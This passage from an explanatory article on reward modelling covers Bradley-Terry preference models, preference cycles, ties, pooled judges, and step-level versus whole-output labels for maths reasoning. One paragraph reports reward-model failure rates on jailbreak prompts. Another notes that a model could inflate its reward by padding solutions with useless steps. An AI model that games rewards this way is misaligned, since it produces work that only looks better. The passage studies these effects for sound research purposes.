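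They also find that better features can make cycles worse. A crude network that doesn't distinguish X from Z treats them as one output, which removes the cycle. A richer network separates them, but then no single score can fit the preferences. In their experiments on three preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Replacing people with an AI judge may not help, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces cycles in language models' choices to a mixture of several consistent orderings.

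One response is to give up the single number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each output a vector. In two dimensions, with vectors (a, b) and (c, d), the log-odds that one output beats the other are:

ad − bc

If the second coordinate is always 1, the formula becomes a − c, which is Bradley-Terry. But three vectors of length 0.89, set 120 degrees apart, reproduce the cycle exactly, with each output beating the next at odds of two to one. On data built to contain cycles, the vector model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. The vector model also scored higher on RewardBench. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes a related approach and splits preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a cyclic part.

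A model that has learned a cycle is hard to use for best-of-N selection, because no output in the cycle is the best one. Methods that allow cycles instead train a language model to win as often as possible against a competing model's outputs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a more conservative approach, which keeps Bradley-Terry as an approximation, looks for groups of similar pairs whose labels contradict each other, and corrects those labels or gives them less weight. Cycles are less of a problem in maths. If the label depends only on whether the final answer is correct, every correct solution beats every incorrect one, and no cycle can arise.

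### The same score against any opponent

A Bradley-Terry model gives an output the same score whatever it is compared with, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's limitations. A judge might find a 300-word answer thorough next to a one-line answer but thin next to a full page. When labellers rank up to nine outputs at once, as they did for Ouyang and colleagues, the other outputs could also affect how they order any two.

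A model that reads both outputs together can account for such effects, but comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 passes, while a Bradley-Terry model can score them all in 100. Zhang and colleagues add that the predictions of models that read both outputs depend on which output comes first, even after training on shuffled pairs. For best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, scoring each output separately is usually worth the loss of context.

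### No ties

The model has no outcome for "equally good", so a judge who sees no difference has to pick one anyway, or the developer has to drop the pair. Statisticians dealt with this long ago. In a 1970 model by Davidson, which Hunter describes, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are in the ratio:

p(A) : p(B) : θ√(p(A) × p(B))

Here θ controls how common ties are. With strengths of 3 and 1 and θ = 1, A wins 52% of comparisons, B wins 17%, and 30% are ties. A still wins three out of four comparisons that aren't ties.

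Counting a tie as half a win for each side is simpler, and Butler and Whelan say it can work well if the goal is only to estimate strengths. In reward-model training, that means a label of 0.5, and the loss for the pair is lowest when the two outputs score equally. Dropping the pair instead loses the evidence that the two outputs are equally good. Training pairs based on final answers routinely leave out ties. In the milk problem, this leaves no comparison between Solutions A and C to keep the reward model from scoring the flawed Solution C higher.

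### Judges with one standard

Pooling everyone's votes treats disagreement as noise around a shared standard. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when the disagreement isn't noise. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the judge is or which instructions the judge received.

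Bradley-Terry training provably ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a scorer that can give any output any score, and a small penalty on large scores. Borda count is a voting rule that doesn't always agree with the majority. Suppose three judges rank three outputs X, Y, Z and two judges rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of the other outputs, but Y has the highest Borda count, at 0.7 compared with 0.6 for X.

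| | Share who prefer it to X | to Y | to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most judges prefer X to Y and X to Z, but the fitted model gives Y the highest score. It gives Y a 58% chance of beating X, although 60% of the judges prefer X. If Z is removed from the data, X gets the highest score, so an output's score can depend on which other outputs are in the dataset. Judges can also gain by lying. If the three who favour X claimed to like Y least, X would get the highest score.

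Pairwise comparisons also don't record how strongly each judge prefers one output. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it then adds 1.2 points per user on average. If the 20% gained only 2 points, mentioning it would reduce value by 0.4 points per user on average, but every user would vote the same way. No training method can tell these two cases apart from the votes alone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Ratings could distinguish them if people use the rating scale in the same way.

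Pooling is harmless when judges' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, because the scores then rank outputs by average value. The scores can depart from that ranking when some outputs divide people more than others do. Dong and colleagues also cite a 2026 result that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make the scores agree with majority preferences.

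Another remedy is to measure the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each output's score. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some pairs record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. The text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness pairs and 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs, but only 0.53 for the two together. This drop revealed the mixture even though the training data did not identify the two kinds of label.

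An ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained on harmlessness pairs alone did so on only 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A version that predicted a distribution of scores for each response, and ranked responses by a very low point in that distribution, cut the rate to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Step-level and whole-output labels also follow different criteria, so pooling them carries a similar risk.

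### If only the order matters

Sun, Shen and Ton propose that a reward model should aim for order consistency, meaning that it should rank outputs as the true reward would. They propose this because any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order leaves the result of best-of-N selection unchanged. Getting the probabilities right as well is harder, and best-of-N selection doesn't require it.

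This allows a simpler method, which splits every pair, labels the chosen output 1 and the rejected output 0, and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual outputs. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. It estimates how likely an output is to win against a typical opponent, which is close to a Borda count. The scores have no free constant, but they still aren't comparable across prompts, because each prompt supplies one winner and one loser, and the labels are the same whether both answers were excellent or both were terrible.

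The comparison of the two methods covered more than 12,000 training runs, using outputs from six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model served as the annotator, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The new reward models were small networks or decision trees on top of fixed embeddings, and they were judged by the quality of the output they picked from 500 candidates.

The classifiers did better overall, and their performance declined less as the labels got noisier. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human preference data probably have a higher error rate than that, given how often labellers disagree with one another, while pairs labelled by checking a final answer may be accurate enough for Bradley-Terry. It isn't clear whether the result applies to reward models trained by updating the whole language model.

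Reinforcement learning also needs more than the order of the scores, because it maximises their average. Suppose one policy always scores 2 and another scores 0 or 3 with equal probability. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Replacing each score r with exp(r) preserves the order but changes the averages to 7.4 and 10.5, so the second policy now has the higher average.

### Comparing outputs to different prompts

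Once a model scores outputs from shared features, it is mathematically possible to compare answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton argue that such pairs should even give better labels, because their answers tend to differ more in quality. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes labeling mistakes likely. In their simulated annotator, quadrupling the variance in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%.

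Cross-prompt pairs did better than same-prompt pairs in the experiments. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked answers out of ten. Training on those pairs often produced a reward model that was no help. When the pairs were the best and worst of ten, crossing prompts made little difference. The two answers in a randomly chosen pair, which is the kind most developers have, were about as similar to each other as the two middle-ranked answers.

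In principle, cross-prompt pairs also solve the problem of the free constant, because they connect the separate pieces of the diagram. The simulated annotator could compare any two outputs by subtracting their scores, but if it learned from same-prompt pairs, the differences between its scores on different prompts are partly arbitrary. A human annotator would have to decide whether a good answer to a hard question beats a perfect answer to an easy one, and people might not agree on what that comparison means.

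### Giving scores an absolute meaning

Newer methods add the missing information directly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that one output beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. If the chosen output is equally likely to be rated 4 or 3, and the rejected one 3 or 2, that chance is 75%. Bradley-Terry, which gives every output's distribution the same fixed shape, is a special case of the method's continuous version. Because a distribution can have two peaks, the model can represent an output that some judges love and others hate.

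Pairs alone still wouldn't fix the scale, since moving both outputs up by one rating leaves the 75% unchanged. The method therefore labels some of the data "good", "normal" or "bad", and trains the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale. This is meant to make it possible to set a threshold for acceptable answers. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but the quality labels contributed little to them. With a 32-billion-parameter backbone, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 74.2 without the labels and 73.9 with them. That makes sense, because the benchmarks test whether the model ranks outputs correctly, which it had already learned from the pairs.

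## What step-level and whole-output comparisons measure

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only which item won each comparison, so the meaning of the scores depends on how the winners were chosen. There are at least three ways to choose the winner when comparing reasoning steps.

### Correct, promising or liked

A step can win a comparison because it is correct, because it makes a correct final answer more likely, or because a judge prefers it. These criteria usually give the same result for a blatant error, but they can give different results for a step that is true but useless.

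The table shows three candidates for the next step in the milk problem after the prefix "68 − 18 = 50". The last column gives invented counts of how often a language model reaches the right answer, 616, when it continues from each candidate.

| Candidate for step 2 | Correct? | Continuations that reach 616 |
|---|---|---|
| Total milk: 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 | Yes | 7 of 8 |
| Yesterday evening's milking exceeded the morning's by 82 − 68 = 14 | Yes | 6 of 8 |
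| Total milk: 68 + 82 = 150 | No | 1 of 8 |

If the criterion is correctness, the first two candidates tie and can't form a pair. If it is success probability, the first wins narrowly, though a stronger model might recover from the digression every time, which would produce another tie. A judge told to look only for errors has no reason to prefer either, while one told to reward progress would clearly choose the first. Lightman and colleagues' annotators could have marked the second "neutral".

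In formal planning puzzles, a program can separate these cases exactly. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated about a million steps from puzzles such as stacking blocks and Sokoban, using a planner that finds optimal solutions. They gave each move one of five grades:

- 0 for a move that the rules don't allow
- 0.25 for a legal move that makes the goal unreachable
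- 0.5 for a move after which the best plan has to return to an earlier state
- 0.75 for a legal move that isn't part of any optimal plan
- 1 for a move that is part of an optimal plan

Pushing a Sokoban box into the wrong corner is legal but makes the puzzle unsolvable, so the move's validity label would be positive and its success label negative. The useless step in the milk problem is closest to the 0.75 grade.

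A dataset can also exclude correctness and record only a judge's preferences. For *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept only reasoning traces with correct final answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged pairs of traces on how efficient and effective their overall structure and individual steps were. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded ties and inconsistent verdicts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the remaining 103,000 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

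Because every training trace was right, this model's score reflects the judge's preferences among correct traces, not whether an answer is right. Choosing traces by this score still improved results by up to 19.3%, so the judge's preferences were related to correctness. This judge would probably have marked down the useless step, because one of the criteria penalises redundant steps.

### Estimating success probability by sampling

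A program estimates a step's success probability by sampling continuations from that step and calculating the fraction that reach the correct answer. If six of eight do, the estimate is 0.75. The step labels in Math-Shepherd, a widely used set of automatically labelled maths solutions, came from continuations like these.

Developers can use the count in several ways. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, here 0.75. A hard label marks a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) describes this practice in several automatic labelling methods. A hard label would mark all three candidates in the table as correct, even the wrong one, because one of its eight continuations reached 616. To build a step-level pair, developers compare the counts for two candidates that follow the same prefix, and the one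 with the higher count becomes the chosen step. The rStar-Math and Tree-PLV projects build pairs from estimates of this kind.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If six succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.93. This uncertainty is one source of errors in sampled step labels. More continuations narrow the interval, but the result still depends on the model that writes them. A weak model might succeed only twice in eight attempts after the correct step, "68 + 82 + 50 = 200", because it struggles with the multiplication at the end. A strong model might succeed seven times after "68 + 82 = 150" because it notices the missing milk and goes back.

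Both counts would be accurate for the model in question, but neither directly measures whether the step is correct. Pisano and Navigli make the same criticism of Math-Shepherd, which they say measures a step's usefulness instead of its correctness. Their planner does not depend on a language model, but it works only on problems with formal rules.

A step's success probability is also different from the change it causes. If the model succeeds six times out of eight from the prefix and six times out of eight after the next step, that step has a success probability of 0.75 but has contributed nothing. The difference matters when adding up step scores along a solution. It doesn't matter within a step-level pair, because both candidates start from the same prefix, and subtracting the prefix's success probability from both leaves the gap between them unchanged.

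### How people judge an unfinished attempt

People who compare unfinished attempts might judge what each attempt has achieved so far, or where it is heading. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge what each attempt has achieved so far. They modeled the probability that a person prefers one clip to another as the logistic function of the difference in total reward collected during the two clips.

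Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret, which is how much a segment loses compared with the best possible decisions. In a task without randomness:

regret = value at the start − (reward collected + value at the end)

Here "value" is the most reward that an agent could still collect from that point. Suppose every move on a grid gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One agent takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both have collected −2 so far, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because it has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back.

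Knox and colleagues tested this on people by teaching 50 participants to play a game with a delivery van, then collecting 1,812 preferences between short segments of driving. On held-out preferences, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for reward so far and 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 means the model typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 57%, so it predicted choices better than the alternatives but not accurately. Reward functions learned with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when the training sets were small. The evidence comes from one simple game, and people may judge mathematical reasoning differently.

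Regret, the value lost by taking a step, gives step preferences a meaning in maths problems where only a correct final answer is rewarded. Reward so far is zero for every unfinished solution, so people who judged by it would be indifferent between any two steps before the last. With regret, both candidates start from the same prefix, so the starting value cancels and the difference between their scores is the value after the chosen step minus the value after the rejected one. A true but useless step has no regret if length isn't penalised, and some regret if every step is penalised.

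With whole-output pairs, it doesn't matter which of the two models is used. Knox and colleagues show that the models give identical predictions when both segments start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete solutions to the same problem meet these conditions.

A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), analyzes what a network learns if people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by reward so far. The network's scores approximate the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available in the same state. The best action gets 0 and every other action gets a negative number. A high score for a reasoning step therefore means that the step was a good choice among the alternatives at that point, even if the prefix is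 already hopeless.

Scores learned from step-level comparisons are suitable for choosing the next step, but adding them up is risky. The loss doesn't fix their zero point, so the model can add the same constant to every step's score. Suppose two flawless solutions have four and six steps, and every step should score 0. If the model adds 0.5 to each step, the solutions total 2 and 3, and the longer one ranks higher. If it subtracts 0.5, they total −2 and −3, and the shorter one ranks higher.

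Knox and colleagues saw the equivalent in small grid tasks, where such errors made agents avoid or seek the end of the task. They compared agents that added up the scores with agents that always took the highest-scoring action. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the direction of the difference matched a prediction based on whether an agent could collect positive total reward by looping.

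Labelling instructions can influence which standard people use. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained some participants to follow one preference model, and changed only the question they asked others. Training brought people's choices close to the intended model, though the effect didn't always carry over to a new task. Changing the question had significant effects only in some settings. Guideline wording therefore probably matters more for step annotation than for comparisons of complete responses, because the preference models largely agree on complete responses.

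### Ranking the steps of one solution

Step-level pairs compare alternatives after one prefix. The Process Q-value Model, or PQM, which Li and Li introduced, ranks the successive steps of a single solution. Its score for a step represents the log-odds of success, so a success probability of 0.75 corresponds to ln 3, or about 1.10. It doesn't need a sampled estimate of this number for each step, because the training uses a theorem about the order the scores should have:

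last wrong step < … < first wrong step ≪ the problem alone < first correct step < … < last correct step

The theorem concerns an ideal model. It assumes that, after a correct prefix, the model's next step is much more likely to be correct than wrong, and that the model is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

Suppose the next step is correct 95% of the time, and the success probability is 0.90 after a correct step and 0.10 after a wrong one. Before the step, the success probability is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. A correct step raises it slightly, to 0.90, and a wrong step cuts it to 0.10. Each further wrong step lowers it again because the model has missed another chance to recover.

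This argument assumes that every correct step removes some of the model's risk of going wrong. A true but useless step leaves all the difficult work to do, so it needn't raise the probability of success. Under the theorem, that step would still rank above the correct steps before it.

The loss resembles Plackett-Luce, with each correct step competing against the earlier correct steps and all the wrong ones. For correct step t, it is:

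−log [ exp(Q(t)) / ( sum of exp(Q) over correct steps up to t + sum of exp(Q + ζ) over wrong steps ) ]

The margin ζ is added to the scores of wrong steps when they are compared with correct ones, which makes them harder to beat. With ζ = 4, a wrong step that scores −3 counts as +1. The problem alone counts as a correct step with a score fixed at 0. This gives every problem the same zero point, which ordinary pairs don't provide. But easy and hard problems then start at the same level, so the scores aren't calibrated success probabilities.

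Li and Li trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Math-Shepherd's labels. They used it to pick the best of 128 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Their main ablation varied the margin and tested a version of the loss that ranks the wrong steps among themselves, as in the theorem. Each column is for a different model that wrote the solutions, and the figures are percentages of problems solved.

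| Selection method | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (one solution) | 24.4 | 18.4 | 37.4 |
| PQM, ζ = 0 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |
| PQM, ζ = 2 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| PQM, ζ = 4 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| PQM, ζ = 16 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Wrong steps also ranked, ζ = 4 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 46.0 |

The margin accounts for much of PQM's success. Without it, the ranking loss scores lower on two of the three sets of solutions than ordinary cross-entropy, which scored 42.0, 37.0 and 39.8 in the main experiment with slightly more training data. The headline result, 51.4 against 39.8 on the Llama solutions, is the comparison most favourable to PQM. With ζ = 4, the gains on the other two sets were 2.6 and 2.0 points, and chance can move a score by about 2 points on a test of 500 problems.

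Ranking the incorrect steps lowered accuracy at ζ = 4. Li and Li attribute the drop to the labels, because the dataset marks every step after the first error as incorrect without checking it.

An experiment also tested the theorem by sampling 32 continuations from each step of 256 solutions, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal model. Success probabilities were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and they moved in the predicted directions.

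In one example from the PQM paper, a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 has a sign error in its fourth step. At that step, the cross-entropy model's estimate drops from 0.85 to 0.63, while PQM's drops from 0.48 to 0.004. PQM locates the error clearly, although it gives the three correct steps scores just below 0, which the theorem rules out.

### What whole-output pairs reveal about steps

If an output's score is the sum of its step scores, the whole-output pair of Solutions A and B is only evidence that A's last three steps have a higher total than B's. The difference could come entirely from step 2 or entirely from the final line, so the pair doesn't show where B went wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

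Comparing other pairs only partly shows which steps deserve credit. Suppose Solution D gets the total of 200 right but then writes 200 − 24 = 186 and reaches 651. A also beats D, and they share their first two steps, so the difference in their scores must come from later steps. But even unlimited comparisons of complete solutions constrain only their total scores. Adding 1 point to a step and subtracting 1 point from every possible next step changes no total, so the loss doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them.

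There is some evidence that whole-output pairs contain information beyond which answer is right. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the model's own output probabilities and needs no separate reward model. They built four kinds of pairs from the same 3,500 problems, one kind for each combination of right and wrong answers in the chosen and rejected outputs.

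The original model averaged about 71.1% on maths tests, and the four trained versions scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Training the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones worked best, but even training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones improved on the original. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning. The differences are small, though, and gains that appear even with the labels reversed could also come from something unrelated to correctness or reasoning quality.

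A second experiment supports their interpretation better. An AI judge rated the reasoning in each output, and the team selected pairs with large differences in quality. The most consistently useful criterion was whether each step follows from the one before. Training on as few as 5,000 selected pairs worked as well as or better than training on the full set of 16,500. The team trained a model to write solutions, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

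### Scoring an unfinished output

Developers often want a reward model to score partial outputs, to steer a language model while it writes. A reward model trained only on complete outputs will score any partial output, but the score may be meaningless. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the Bradley-Terry loss on complete outputs allows arbitrary scores for partial ones.

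Suppose a reward model gives the finished Solution A a score of 3.2. Its scores after each of the four steps could be 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. They could also be 0, 0, 0 and 3.2, or 50, −7, 12 and 3.2. The loss is the same in each case because it includes only the final score. In the second case, the reward model would provide no guidance until the last step.

The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network computes all its scores with the same parameters, so its partial scores could still happen to be sensible because of how it generalises. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut some of the pairs short, and two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's scores matched their choices 80% of the time on complete summaries, but only 50% of the time on summaries cut to a quarter of their length, 43% at half and 50% at three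 quarters. With about ten pairs at each length, these figures are very rough, but they give no sign that the partial scores were useful.

Their remedy is to train on prefixes too, giving each prefix the label of the complete output. Solutions A and B have identical prefixes after step 1, so the reward gap is zero and that comparison has no effect on training. After step 2, the prefix containing "200" is correctly preferred to the one containing "150". Labelling each solution separately would have marked B's correct first step as incorrect.

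With inherited labels, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, σ(gap) is the probability that a complete output starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second. This is close to a success probability, except that the continuations come from whichever models or people wrote the training data.

On a summarisation task, guiding a language model with these scores produced an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 when the scores came from a reward model trained only on complete outputs. Fine-tuning the language model with reinforcement learning reached 2.41. On a dialogue task, the improvement was small, from −0.97 to −0.88, and not statistically significant.

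*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes giving each prefix the score of its best possible completion. An extra loss term pushes a prefix's score towards the highest score available after one more token. In maths, this standard is lenient, because a prefix from which one continuation in a hundred succeeds would score as high as one from which they all do.

### Implicit process rewards

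Another way round the problem is to build the reward model so that scores for complete outputs determine the scores for prefixes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) do this in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. Their reward model has no scalar head. It is a language model, and its score for an output compares the probability it assigns to that output with the probability from a fixed reference model:

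r(output) = β log [ π(output) / π_ref(output) ]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a positive constant. The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. The reward for one step is the part of the sum that comes from its tokens:

r(step) = β log [ π(step | prefix) / π_ref(step | prefix) ]

If training raises the probability of "68 + 82 + 50 = 200" from 0.3 to 0.6, and β is 0.1, the step's reward is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.07. If training lowers the probability of "68 + 82 = 150" from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is about −0.14. Training needs only outcome data, either whole-output pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, which amounts to DPO, or single outcome labels with cross-entropy. Rashid and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Rafailov and colleagues that uses the same ratio for single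 tokens.

This design removes the freedom in the theorem about partial scores. The probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to 1, which ties each prefix's score to the scores of its completions:

score of prefix = β log ( average of exp(r(output) / β) )

The average is over the reference model's continuations from that prefix. Suppose half of them have a reward of 1 and the other half −1. With β = 10, the prefix scores 0.05, close to the ordinary average of 0. With β = 0.1, it scores 0.93, close to the best completion's reward of 1. An implicit reward therefore measures how well the reference model's continuations would turn out, and a smaller β gives more weight to the best ones.

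The formula makes the step scores consistent with the model's scores for complete outputs, but those scores can still be wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that their models selected better maths solutions than a model trained on Math-Shepherd-style step labels, while using less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding step labels to the training did not improve the results further.

Finding errors is harder for these models. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the method by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 197,000 outcome-labelled solutions. They tested it on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The retrained model scored 41.5, while the original Qwen3 model scored 63.8 when asked to check the steps. The retrained model did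 slightly better than a majority vote at choosing among eight solutions, with 68.8% against 67.8%. The poor result on ProcessBench may be partly because the benchmark tests whether steps are correct, while implicit rewards measure the chance of reaching a correct answer.

### Are outcome labels enough in principle?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning a good policy from outcome labels needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning it from step labels. This contradicts the common belief that outcome supervision is fundamentally harder.

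The result requires the total reward to be the sum of step rewards and the learner's class of reward functions to include the true one. The training data must also cover the situations a good policy would encounter and the actions it would take. This last condition is demanding for language models. If a situation is the whole prefix, covering every possible last step means covering every complete solution that a good model might write. Learning from step labels would need the same coverage, so the comparison still holds, but learning from either kind of data could be very hard. The theorem concerns the quality of the final policy and doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the correct label for each step.

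A second result applies when the developer can check final answers or sample continuations. Any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward. For a reasoning step, the advantage is the change in success probability that the step causes. Suppose Solution A's success probability is 0.60 before the first step and 0.75, 0.875, 0.95 and 1 after the four steps. The changes are 0.15, 0.125, 0.075 and 0.05, which add up to 0.40, or 1 minus the starting value. For an incorrect solution to the same problem, the changes add up to −0.60, or 0 minus the starting value. A correct solution therefore totals exactly 1 more than an incorrect one, whichever model wrote the continuations.

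Rewarding each step by the change in success probability partly solves the earlier problem with sampled estimates. Individual step rewards still depend on the model used to continue the solution, but this dependence cancels when complete solutions are compared. A useless step that leaves the success probability at 0.75 gets a reward of zero. If the reward were the success probability, that step would get 0.75, and a language model could increase its total reward by adding useless steps.

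### Step labels from outcome-only reinforcement learning

Fan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that outcome labels can produce accurate step judgments. Their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), trains a language model to reason about a solution in writing, label each step as valid or invalid, and then predict whether the whole solution is correct. The model receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so the step labels never affect the reward directly. The model checks each solution several times, and training makes all the text in the successful checks more likely, including the step labels.

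With 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, this method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruct model's score on ProcessBench from 63.8 to 77.7. A version of the model trained for longer reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 when prompted for the same task, and a 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3.

Fan and colleagues explain the improvement with a lower bound on how much information the written reasoning contains about the step labels:

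information about steps ≥ H(outcome) − H(error rate) − H(outcome given step labels)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and all the quantities are conditional on the information available to the model before it starts to reason. Suppose the outcome has two equally likely values given that information, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the final predictions are wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If knowing the step labels leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

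The bound is weaker when the model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, when its predictions stay inaccurate, or when step labels don't determine the outcome, as when a flawed solution reaches the right answer. It also can't exceed 1 bit, because the outcome is either right or wrong, whereas locating the first error in an eight-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can take up to 3.2 bits. The bound therefore can't account for all of the model's accuracy, and much of that accuracy probably comes from checking skills the model already had.

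The experimental results are consistent with this. Training the model to give only labels, without written reasoning, improved the ProcessBench score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is less prone to checking step by step, quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step judgments peaked early and then got worse. Gains were also smaller for tool-using agents, averaging 2.5 to 5.4 points, because an agent can fail by leaving out an action without taking a clearly wrong step.

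TIPS doesn't use preference pairs or a scalar score. Its success doesn't show that a Bradley-Terry model trained on whole outputs will learn to judge steps, because that model isn't required to label incorrect steps explicitly.

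## Training one model on both kinds of pairs

Step-level pairs often come from a search tree. A language model writes several candidates for the first step, several continuations of each candidate, and so on until the branches reach final answers. Each finished branch is also a whole output, so one tree can supply both kinds of pair. But mixing the two kinds still leaves out some useful comparisons.

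### Siblings and cousins

Suppose a problem has two candidate first steps, A and B. The second step can be A1 or A2 after A, and B1 or B2 after B. The table shows the success probability at each point and two sets of scores a reward model might give.

| Prefix ends with | Success probability | First scoring | Second scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| A1 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
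| A2 | 0.7 | 1 | −1 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| B2 | 0.0 | −2 | 2 |

The tree gives three step-level pairs: A beats B, A1 beats A2, and B1 beats B2. In both scorings, every chosen step scores 2 points more than its rejected sibling, so the loss on each pair is 0.13. But the second scoring puts B1 5 points above A2, although the model succeeds less often from B1 than from A2. No sibling pair compares these two steps because they are cousins, meaning they sit at the same level of the tree but follow different prefixes.

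Greedy search avoids this problem because it compares only siblings. Under both scorings, it picks the better first step, A, and then the better step after it, A1. A beam search that keeps two prefixes at each level would keep A and B, expand both, and choose among all four second steps. It would keep A1 and A2 under the first scoring but B1 and B2 under the second, which lowers the highest success probability among the remaining prefixes from 0.9 to 0.4.

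Whole-output pairs can compare solutions from different branches, but they don't connect the steps in one branch to the steps in the other. Suppose one solution goes through A2 to the right answer and another goes through B1 to a wrong one. The first solution beats the second, but the loss includes only the scores at the ends of the two solutions. In Ford's diagram of arrows, this pair adds two new items with an arrow between them, and A2 and B1 are still unconnected.

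The pair does relate A2 to B1 if the developer applies the loss to matching prefixes along the whole path, as Rashid and colleagues did. Suppose the developer repeatedly samples one continuation from each and keeps the cases where exactly one is right. Only the continuation from A2 is right with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and only the one from B1 is right with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A2 therefore wins 78% of the comparisons kept, and the best-fitting gap is ln(0.42 / 0.12), or 1.25.

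That gap is exactly the difference between the log-odds of success at A2 and at B1. The same calculation works for any two prefixes of one problem, so enough pairs of this sort would put the whole tree on one scale. (B2 never succeeds, so its score would fall without bound.)

A developer could also pair A2 with B1, since the tree already has a success estimate for each. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes pairwise training on two candidate steps or two partial traces, which would cover this case. However, most designs build their step-level pairs from siblings.

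### Scoring unfinished text after training on finished text

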